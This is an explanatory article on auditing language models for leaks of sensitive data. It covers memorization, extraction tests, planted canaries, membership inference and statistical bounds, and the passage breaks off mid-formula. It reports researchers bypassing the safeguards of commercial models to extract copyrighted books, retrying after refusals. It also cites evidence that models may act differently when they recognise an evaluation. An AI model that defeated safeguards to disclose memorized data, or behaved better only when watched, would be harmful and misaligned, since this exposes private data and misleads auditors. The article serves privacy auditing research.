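# Auditing language model internals for guarantees about sensitive data

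## What is there to audit in a language model, and what would a guarantee say?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Hospitals, banks and public offices use such models to summarise files and draft letters, so the models process a lot of confidential text. Some of it is used in training, which sets the model's internal numbers, and more is in the documents that staff later give the model to work on. An audit for sensitive data tries to establish what the model could disclose, to whom, and how certain the answer is. Auditors can send the model prompts and examine its replies. Sometimes they can also examine its internal numbers, though nobody can yet read those the way an engineer reads a program.

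Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its numerical parameters so that anyone can run it. The hospital fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on several years of patient letters so that its drafts match the house style. On the wards, the model then processes new records every day and drafts discharge summaries. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They fine-tuned an open-weight model with nine billion parameters on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices, then measured what information from the notes appeared in its output.

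### How a model turns text into a prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe each layer as two steps that add something to the lists h:

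h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions in the text, so the list at the word "her" can hold information about the patient named four lines earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers that a model computes as it processes an input are its activations, and they change with every input. The numbers that define the two steps are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The context is the text that the model receives during use, including instructions, the open patient record, and earlier turns of a conversation.

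Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, writes the last step compactly. If h_L is the final activation at the last token,

probabilities of the next token = softmax(W · norm(h_L))

Here norm rescales the list, the matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive numbers that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the whole computation.

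Any guarantee about disclosure depends on the decoding rule. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero (rounding aside), so under unrestricted random sampling every string of the permitted length has some chance of appearing, including strings that contain private data. The claim that a model cannot output a given string can therefore be true only of the weights together with a decoding rule, and often a guarantee can only limit the probability of that output.

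### Where the letters can be

During training, software measures how badly the model predicted each next token of a passage and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights mostly come to encode general patterns, such as the usual order of a discharge letter. Sometimes they also encode particular text beyond what general patterns would predict, which researchers call memorization. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models in the GPT family can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters; if the same rate held, a nine-billion-parameter model could hold about four gigabytes. That is an upper limit on memorized data of every kind, so the clinical experiment is more informative about private data. Ronaghi and colleagues prompted their model with a patient's name, date of birth,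 latest visit date, provider and practice location, roughly what an appointment reminder contains. Of the resulting texts, 95.9% repeated at least thirty consecutive tokens from that patient's notes.

The records that the model processes on the wards enter as context instead. Processing them doesn't change the weights, but the surrounding software can store data from them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what an organisation that deploys a model typically holds: logs, prompts, traces of the actions an AI agent took, and retrieval stores, which are collections of documents that the software searches for material to add to the context. Serving software also keeps activations. It saves intermediate results from the attention step in a key-value cache because recomputing them for every earlier token would be slow, and some systems keep that cache for later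 requests.

An administrator would be wrong to treat a file of activations as harmless, even though it looks like noise, because the original text can be recovered from it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer (the layered design described above), with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, different prompts produce different final activations with probability one. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, recovers the text by trying candidate first tokens until one reproduces the stored activation, fixing that token, and moving on to the next position. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer, both of which an insider at the hospital could have. The proof does not cover some deployments, because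 rounding the numbers to fewer digits can in principle create collisions. Even so, it is prudent to assume that any cached or logged activation is what Bell calls a "functionally lossless record" of the input. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a provider who holds the key-value cache of a single layer can recover the user's prompt.

For an audit, logs and caches count as copies of the records. An administrator can list, protect and delete these copies, but doing the same for any records held in the weights is harder.

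### No row to look up, no variable to trace

If the letters sat in a database, an administrator could search for the patient's number and either find the matching rows or establish that there were none. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the variable that holds the diagnosis and follow it through the code to every place where the program displays it or sends it on. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites a well-known comparison by the researcher Chris Olah, who likened studying a network's internals to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with neurons in the place of variables. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value per token. The main obstacle, the paper notes, is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so an analyst who finds a neuron active on the word "HIV" has learned little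 about what else it does. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model encodes more features than its activations have dimensions and so has to overlap them. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

A single fact is spread over many of a model's weights. The hospital would probably fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. *User as Engram* (2026) compared LoRA with writing a fact to a fixed address in a lookup table. The table entry changed activations only where the model looked up that address, whereas a LoRA that learned the same fact changed them at every position in every layer, even on unrelated text. The hospital could remove what the model learned from all the letters by deleting the LoRA file, but it could not remove just one patient's information from the file.

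The spread is uneven, which helps researchers narrow down where to look. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that the lower layers were most involved in memorization across one family of models, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes factual associations as "distributed but partially localizable". But partial localization is far from enough for a search, because a layer or neuron may help to retrieve a memory without storing all of it, as *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) observes.

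One parameter also serves many facts, as well as general language ability. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 further stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached canaries to the repeated stories. Canaries are artificial secrets, here strings of random tokens, that researchers plant to measure leakage. They then tried to remove the memorized material by switching off the neurons that seemed responsible. Removing ordinary stories damaged the model more than removing random strings did, and they proved for a simplified network that training favours entangling memorized text with general ability. Patient letters are ordinary prose, so success at removing canaries would be a poor guide to whether the hospital could remove the letters.

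Even if better tools eventually find the right parameters, it will be hard to know that they have. As Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) explain in *LACUNA*, nobody has an independent record of which parameters store which fact in an ordinary model, such as the hospital's. Testing one localization method against the output of another measures only whether the two agree. To get a reliable record, they had to create it in advance. They chose random sets of weights, and during training they let the details of each group of invented people alter only the set assigned to that group.

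### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose the hospital announces that its model does not leak patient data. Nobody could check that sentence as it stands. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, supply most of the missing parts in a form exact enough for proof. Let M be the model with its decoding rule, p a prompt, r the random numbers that decoding uses, and J a judge, i.e. a procedure that returns 1 if an output counts as a leak and 0 if it does not. The leak probability of a prompt is

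q(p) = Pr over r [ J(M(p; r)) = 1 ]

and the guarantee is that q(p) ≤ τ for every prompt p in a declared domain, where τ is the permitted probability of failure.

The judge determines which property is guaranteed, so a guarantee means little if the judge misses leaks. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 inpatient records and used an automatic tool, with manual confirmation, to find 3,192 items of protected health information in its outputs. When they read 200 of the outputs that overlapped with the source records, they found 30 such items that the tool had missed. They also found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition, including diagnoses and family relationships. A judge built on that tool alone would have missed all of these. Feng and Stiller point out that a judge given only the output cannot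 determine where its content came from. If a nurse pastes in a letter and asks for a summary, the judge may therefore count the summary as a leak.

The domain is the set of inputs that the guarantee covers. A guarantee about the fixed forms that the ward software generates does not extend to a free-text box. Feng and Stiller's attacker may choose any prompt in the domain, so the guarantee covers lucky guesses as well as inside knowledge. Measured audits instead have to assume a particular adversary, and the result depends heavily on which one. Ronaghi and colleagues scored how well their model's output separated patients with a sensitive diagnosis from patients without it, on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the same weights, an adversary who knew only public facts such as age and occupation got 0.53 on average over six diagnoses, while one who had the appointment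 details got 0.74, and 0.91 for abortion.

A guarantee that permits some probability of a leak should also state how many uses it covers. At 10,000 replies a day, a limit of one in a million per reply allows about one leak every hundred days, and an attacker who finds the worst prompt can send it repeatedly. The guarantee should also state the conditions under which the model runs. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for one of their 48 pairings of a secret with a fine-tuned model.

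The last question is who can check. With black-box access, a person can submit inputs and see outputs, and judging a model on these alone is called behavioural testing. White-box access adds the weights and activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts access to training data, source code, logs and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The meaning of "grey-box" varies. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) it means a limited view of the internals, while in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* it means access to the logs and prompts but not the internals. The widely cited *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need more than queries and should disclose what access they had.

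### Evidence and certificates

A certificate is an argument, checkable by others, that the stated property holds for every case in the stated domain. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the property holds. A single leaking reply refutes a claim of zero leakage, and anyone with the same model and settings can confirm it by running the prompt again. Evidence and a certificate differ most when an audit finds no leak, because an untried prompt could still produce one. Feng and Stiller allow two ways to rule this out: evaluating the whole domain, or giving a sound argument from the model's structure. When decoding is random, two runs of a test that samples the model's replies can also lead to different conclusions, as *BEAVER* (2025) notes. Its tool instead explores the model's output distribution and computes sound bounds on the probability that the reply to a given prompt has a stated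 property.

Certificates also depend on assumptions. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists conditions under which a proof of safety carries over to the deployed system. The program that checks the proof must accept only genuine proofs, the underlying theory must be consistent, and the mathematical definitions must be adequate. The last condition is the weak point for patient data, because someone has to define "leak" before anyone can prove that a model doesn't leak. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) separates establishing a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in a particular use. Good evidence about how often a model leaks may well be enough to justify deploying it, but the hospital should describe it as evidence rather than a guarantee.

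### Five claims that sound alike

People use "the data is safe" for at least five different claims.

1. Non-emission: run in a stated way, the model will not output this text, or will do so with at most a stated probability.
2. Limited influence: this record changed the result of training by at most a stated amount.
3. Non-interference: the outputs that a given person sees would be the same whatever this secret was.
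4. Confinement: the data did not leave this machine or network.
5. Program identity: the weights and software that ran were the ones the operator named.

The clinical experiment showed that a model can emit sensitive data even when that data is confined. Ronaghi and colleagues kept all data inside an access-controlled computing environment, but the model there would still reproduce patient notes for anyone who had a login and an appointment reminder. Publishing the weights would have released much of the content of the clinical text, even if no records left the environment. A claim of confinement therefore has to cover the weights as well as the records.

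A model can also output text that appears in a record that did not influence it. Of the tokens that the clinical model copied from a patient's notes when prompted with appointment details, 36% were template phrases, and 45% of the copied passages occurred in several patients' notes. A model that had never processed Mrs Smith's letter could therefore produce some of its sentences exactly. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. With only public facts in the prompt, the two groups scored the same. With appointment details, patients whose notes were in the training data scored 0.22 higher on average, and 0.32 higher for HIV. This is strong evidence that training on those patients' notes caused the disclosure, but it is an average over groups and does not bound the influence of any one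 record.

Non-interference is stricter than non-emission, because a filter can delete a diagnosis from every reply while the advice in the reply still depends on it. A search of the stored text can also miss this dependence. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a test bed for reusing key-value caches, computed caches from prompts in which a family name preceded a passage of context, then kept only the part of the cache for the passage, which did not contain the name. When that part was reused to answer a later question, 35 of 100 names surfaced. The test bed now computes reusable caches from the document alone.

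The other claims depend on program identity, although confirming which program is running does not show how it behaves, and a correctly identified program may still leak data. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers update a model after testing, the results describe an earlier version. A hospital that fine-tunes its model on new letters every month but tests it once a year has results for a model it no longer runs.

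### What the patient, the hospital and the regulator need

A patient whose letters were in the training set needs non-emission to anyone who has no right to see them. Limited influence would serve the patient better, because it does not depend on guessing which prompts an attacker will try. For a new record on the ward, the patient needs non-interference, but only with respect to other people. The patient's own doctor wants a summary that depends on the record, but the doctor treating someone in the next bed should get exactly what the model would have produced if the record had been different.

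The hospital is responsible for all of this, and it also needs confinement that covers its logs, caches and fine-tuned weights as well as the letters. It needs program identity to be sure that the version used on the wards is the one it tested. It has the weights and its own letters, which is more than most customers of an AI company get, but it doesn't have the original developer's training data, so it has no list of what the model may have memorized before the hospital received it.

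A regulator first needs to establish program identity, because findings about one set of weights do not transfer to another. It then needs to establish whichever claims the hospital has made to patients, each with its domain, adversary and permitted probability written down. Which of these claims the law requires is a separate question. The regulator may struggle to get enough access to do this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats an outside regulator as the standard example of a black-box investigator, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that third parties examining the leading companies' systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. A regulator with a login to the ward application could find a leak, but it could not establish any of the five claims, except perhaps non-emission over a set of prompts small enough to test exhaustively with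 deterministic decoding.

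## What do tests of a model's outputs find?

Researchers test for memorized data in four main ways. They give a model the start of a training text and check whether it produces the rest, calculate the probability the model assigns to the rest, plant artificial secrets before training and try to recover them, or try to infer whether a record was in the training data. All four rely on the model's outputs, and some also need the probability of each token, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model but many commercial services do not reveal.

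### Completing a training text

The standard extraction test uses 100 consecutive tokens from a text that the tester knows was in the training data. The model receives the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and continues the text by choosing the most probable token at each step. If the next 50 tokens it produces exactly match the remaining 50 in the original, the test counts the text as extracted. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure in both research and developers' release reports. The hospital could run this test on its own letters, since it has both the letters and the model.

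This procedure examines only one continuation per prefix, so it misses a memorized text whenever some other wording is slightly more probable at any step. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model did not reproduce one passage in the standard test, yet it assigned the exact text a probability of 14.3%, so random sampling would produce the passage word for word about one time in seven.

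Probabilistic extraction measures that probability directly. For a prefix followed by the tokens s₁ to s₅₀, it is

p = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁ … s₄₉)

A single pass of the model over the known text gives the probability of each token, so the tester can calculate p without sampling any replies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a text as extractable if p is at least 0.001. Over 50 tokens, that threshold requires an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.87 per token.

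If each attempt produces the text with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ten attempts would produce the text only about 1% of the time, while 3,000 would produce it about 95% of the time. The probabilistic test finds more than the standard test. It extracted 1.42% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the published training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, while the standard test extracted 0.61%.

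### Books recovered from commercial models

A team led by Nicholas Carlini first showed in 2021 that large language models can reproduce stretches of their training data. In 2025, a team led by A. Feder Cooper recovered entire books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B. The model's weights are open, so the researchers could choose the decoding rule and had no safeguards to overcome. Commercial developers train their models to refuse such requests and often filter the replies, so it was unclear whether books could also be extracted from their models.

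Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short passage from the start of each book, then repeatedly asked the model to go on, without giving it any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get around the safeguards. To score the results, they divided the number of recovered words by the length of the book, and they counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run on each model gave these results:

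| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none could continue even its opening.

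These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one. GPT-4.1's result partly reflects its safeguards, since the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

Tests on famous novels are also a poor guide to whether a model has memorized a patient's letter. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that duplicates in the training data make memorization more likely, and popular books circulate in many copies. The same work cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The tests on books do show, however, that safeguards may hide memorized text without removing it.

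### False positives and matched controls

A model can also produce a training text without having memorized it. In the simplest case, a user includes the text in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tested this with 3,000 training texts and 3,000 other texts, and the model repeated both kinds equally often. They found the same flaw in a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked as well on something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training, as it did on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky.

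Matching a short text is weaker evidence of memorization, because a good model can often guess the next few words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from articles written after its training ended. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. Ordinary predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match was much stronger evidence that the model had memorized the passage.

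They turn this comparison into a formal test. The tester scores N controls, texts that are similar to the candidate but were not in the training data, in exactly the same way as the candidate. Then

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose the hospital holds back 99 letters from training and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. It may then claim that the model memorized a letter only if that letter scores higher than all 99 controls. The rate applies to each letter separately, so testing 10,000 letters could produce about 100 false claims. The controls must also contain only text that the model did not see in training. Clinicians copy paragraphs between letters, so a held-back letter would be a bad control if the same patient's other letters were in the training data. The test limits only false positives, so a letter that doesn't score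 higher than all the controls may still be in the weights.

### Personal details that a model can guess

Email addresses and phone numbers are short, and the surrounding text often reveals them. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far this explains reported leaks. They used three multilingual models with public training data and collected names, email addresses and phone numbers from that data in 32 languages. For each address or number, they gave the model the 100 tokens before it. They also measured the cue, which is the share of the target already in the prompt, using the longest string the two shared.

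The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers, or 1.08% and 0.23% of those tested. The average cue, which measures how much of the target the prompt reveals, was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers excluded prompts that revealed at least half of the target, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the prompt gave only details about a person, such as a name, about 80% of the addresses that the models recovered were Gmail addresses, most close to the person's name.

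Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the memorization of personal information. Their evidence is convincing for the models they tested, but those models are fairly old and small. The study also leaves out fine-tuning, which exposed patients' information in the clinical experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues. Excluding prompts with strong cues may also hide some real memorization, since a model could have memorized an address even if the address is easy to guess.

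For the patient, a correctly guessed phone number is still a disclosure. But whether the model memorized the number or inferred it affects the remedy, because removing a record from the training data will not stop a model from inferring its contents from other information.

### Leaks that exact matching misses

Tests that require an exact match also undercount leaks, since a medical letter with one comma out of place still reveals the diagnosis. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore count any continuation within five edits of the original 50 tokens, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The probability of a near-verbatim leak is the sum of the probabilities of all such continuations. Nobody can compute that sum in full, because replacing just two tokens allows more than a trillion variants. Estimating it by sampling can take about 100,000 replies per passage.

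Instead, they use a search that keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The search may miss some variants, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability. The search takes about as much computation as sampling 20 replies.

On the Wikipedia passages, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable texts from 1.42% to 2.57%, while the rate for articles written after training stayed near zero. The effect was larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B. The search found 1,606 passages that exact matching had missed, and for 1,289 of them the exact text had a probability of zero under the decoding rule. In one example, the model produced, with probability 0.777, a near-copy with different spacing around a dash. A hospital that searched only for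 exact copies of its letters would miss leaks like this.

Test results also depend on the choice of prompts. Ordinary prompts can miss memorized text that further fine-tuning on other data can bring out, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out.

### Planted secrets

With canaries, the tester knows exactly which secret the model could have memorized, for instance a four-digit code, and can measure how strongly the trained model prefers it to the alternatives. The usual measure is exposure:

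exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

To get the rank, the tester sorts the candidates by the probability the model gives each one. There are 10,000 four-digit codes, so exposure is 13.29 if the true code comes first, 6.64 if it comes hundredth, and 1 if it comes in the middle, as it typically would if the model had learned nothing about it. Each extra point of exposure corresponds to half the rank. Exposure can therefore reveal partial memorization before the model outputs the code. A code that ranks first may still not appear in a reply, so testers should also measure actual recovery.

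*Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), shows how much the result depends on the design of the canary. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 20 billion parameters to classify bank customers' queries and added a code to some of the answers it had to learn. In one version, the query also contained the code. In the other it didn't, so the model could only produce the code from memory. Median exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the code was missing from the query, but was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions when the query contained it. The model trained with the code in the query had learned to copy it, and when the researchers put a different code there, the model always reproduced the new one.

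An audit that used only visible codes would thus have found almost no risk in a training process that readily memorizes other secrets. The hospital could make this mistake if it trains the model to turn clinical notes into letters. A diagnosis that is in both the notes and the letter resembles the visible code. A phone number that is only in the letter resembles the missing code, and the model is more likely to memorize it, so the hospital would need canaries of both kinds.

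Exposure also depends on when canaries appear in training and how often other canaries appear. In a smaller model, moving eight repetitions of the same canaries from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. In the banking model, this effect reversed when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fell during training. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all canaries appeared equally often, but reached the maximum when other canaries appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low result under one design is not enough evidence of low risk under another.

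### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference is the attempt to decide whether a given record was in the training data. The tester computes a score for the record, such as how well the model predicts it, and answers yes if the score is above a threshold. But some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model has seen them. One common method, Zlib, partly corrects for this by comparing the model's score with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.

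Many published results were unreliable because the training texts differed from the comparison texts in other ways, such as their date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that on some of the benchmarks used, methods that never query the model did far better than the published attacks. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences by matching the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. They also left out comparison texts that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. A classifier that saw only the words in each text then scored 0.50, which is chance.

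On this benchmark, the best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68 (the same scale as AUROC), meaning it would rank a random training text above a random comparison text about 68% of the time. That is much too weak to tell a patient whether one letter was in a general model's training data. Results varied with the kind of text, and curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the training and comparison texts, some methods' scores moved by as much as 0.42, so a high score may reflect the choice of comparison texts more than the model.

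A whole collection is easier to detect than a single document because many weak signals add up. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding related text to a prompt helps the model predict a document or interferes with what it has memorized. On 11 open models, this method separated training collections from other collections with an average AUC of 0.95, but the other collections were more recent, which may account for some of the separation.

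Lau and colleagues also tested newer commercial models, with much less clear results. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered like an assistant instead of continuing the document, which made the test unreliable. For Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, collections that were probably in the training data scored close to texts from 2026. The results therefore do not establish what was in these models' training data. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn this feature from newer models.

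### The case for testing

The strongest argument for testing is that a single leak disproves a claim of zero leakage, without any theory of the model's internals. Such findings can also have practical consequences. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, after finding that leading models reproduced the reference solutions almost word for word.

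Tests also measure what a user could realistically obtain, which may be much less than the weights contain. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least probable passages that still counted as memorized would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand attempts per second.

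Most users are not trying to extract training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave three open models ordinary sentences and searched the full training data for each reply. At most 3 replies in 10,000 were complete copies of at least 50 tokens, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompt was the start of a training document. But in three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much training text or more with no prompt as with those openings. Most of it was text with many duplicates, such as software licences and templates. The hospital should therefore also check what its model writes when given an empty form.

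Finally, tests are cheap. Extracting three quarters of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44. Tests are also easy to repeat on a fixed set of weights, but less so on commercial systems, which their providers keep changing. The hospital controls its own model, so it could run the same tests after every monthly fine-tuning, with some letters held back as controls. If a version leaked, the hospital could keep it off the wards.

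## Why does a clean test not show that nothing can leak?

A test that finds no leak is harder to interpret than one that finds a leak. With M for the model and its decoding rule, p for a prompt, r for the random numbers and J for the judge, as before, the claim that the model can leak is

there are a prompt p and random numbers r with J(M(p; r)) = 1

One example proves this claim. The claim that the model cannot leak is the opposite:

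for every prompt p and all random numbers r, J(M(p; r)) = 0

A clean reply shows only that the model did not leak sensitive data for one prompt and one draw of the random numbers used in sampling. Clean replies cannot prove that nothing can leak unless every combination of prompt and draw has been tested.

Testers can try every possible prompt only when there are few of them. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that the vocabulary of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens. A free-text box on the wards accepts much longer prompts.

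A clean result on one prompt is not good evidence about similar prompts, because similar prompts often have quite different leak probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. They then estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful answer. The open model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million replies when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but in 19% of replies when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". The second wording was the worst of the 25, but a user could easily have typed it.

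Testing only one reply per prompt can also miss a risk. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. Only 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer when they took the model's most probable reply, but 74.0% got at least one when they drew 10,000 random replies to each request. These experiments concern harmful advice, not patient data, but a hospital that samples its model's replies at random faces the same problem.

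### What a clean sample does show

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from a fixed distribution, runs each one once, and sees no leak. If the average leak rate is μ, the chance of this result is (1 − μ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the value of μ at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 10,000 clean prompts, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A service that handles ten million prompts a day could therefore leak 3,000 times a day and still be compatible with the test. The hospital, with 10,000 replies a day, could leak three times a day. The tester would need 30 million clean prompts to bring the bound for the larger service down to one leak a day.

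The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The calculation shows only which rates the test has not ruled out. It does not show that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability depends on how likely each rate was before the test.

Feng and Stiller state that the bound holds only if the tester fixes n in advance and draws each prompt independently, with fresh random numbers. If the hospital kept retraining its model until a particular set of 10,000 prompts produced no detected leaks, it could not apply the formula to that set, because it would have selected the model for passing. The bound also covers only the leaks that the judge recognises. If the judge catches half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/n.

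### When someone else chooses the prompts

The bound applies to the average leak rate over the tester's prompts, but users may send different ones. If no prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the leak rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test, so the bound becomes 3c/n. If users send prompts that the tester had no chance of drawing, there is no bound. The hospital could keep c close to 1 by drawing its test prompts from recent ward logs, but only until staff begin to use the model for something new.

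An attacker looks for the prompt most likely to cause a leak, rather than sampling prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million always produces a patient's diagnosis and the others never do. A random test of 10,000 prompts would come back clean 99% of the time, yet anyone who knew the right prompt would get the diagnosis every time. Such a prompt can be ordinary. For the clinical model of Ronaghi and colleagues, the details in an appointment reminder were enough.

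The model may also behave differently in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A model trained to refuse requests for patient data could refuse more reliably when it recognises a test. The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which altering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

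### How often a small audit misses a planted secret

Feng and Stiller built cases small enough to check completely, so that they could measure what a limited audit misses. They invented 16-character secrets, linked each to a project name, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on them. They also trained three versions of each model to refuse requests for the secrets, with progressively broader refusal training. Each version had eight secrets, which gave 48 secret-model pairs.

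For each secret, the researchers generated 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four parts: the role framing, the request, the form of the answer, and the circumstances. They needed only one reply per prompt because the models always chose the most probable token. Their judge ignored spaces and punctuation when checking for the secret and also decoded base64, a common way to write data as plain characters, so a thinly disguised secret still counted as a leak.

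When the researchers ran every prompt separately, 30 of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt. Among those 30, the number of leaking prompts ranged from 1 to 722, and 13 pairs had seven or fewer. Without the fine-tuning, the models never produced a secret.

Feng and Stiller then calculated what an auditor would miss by checking only 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random. If w prompts leak, the chance of missing all of them is

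C(4096 − w, 256) / C(4096, 256)

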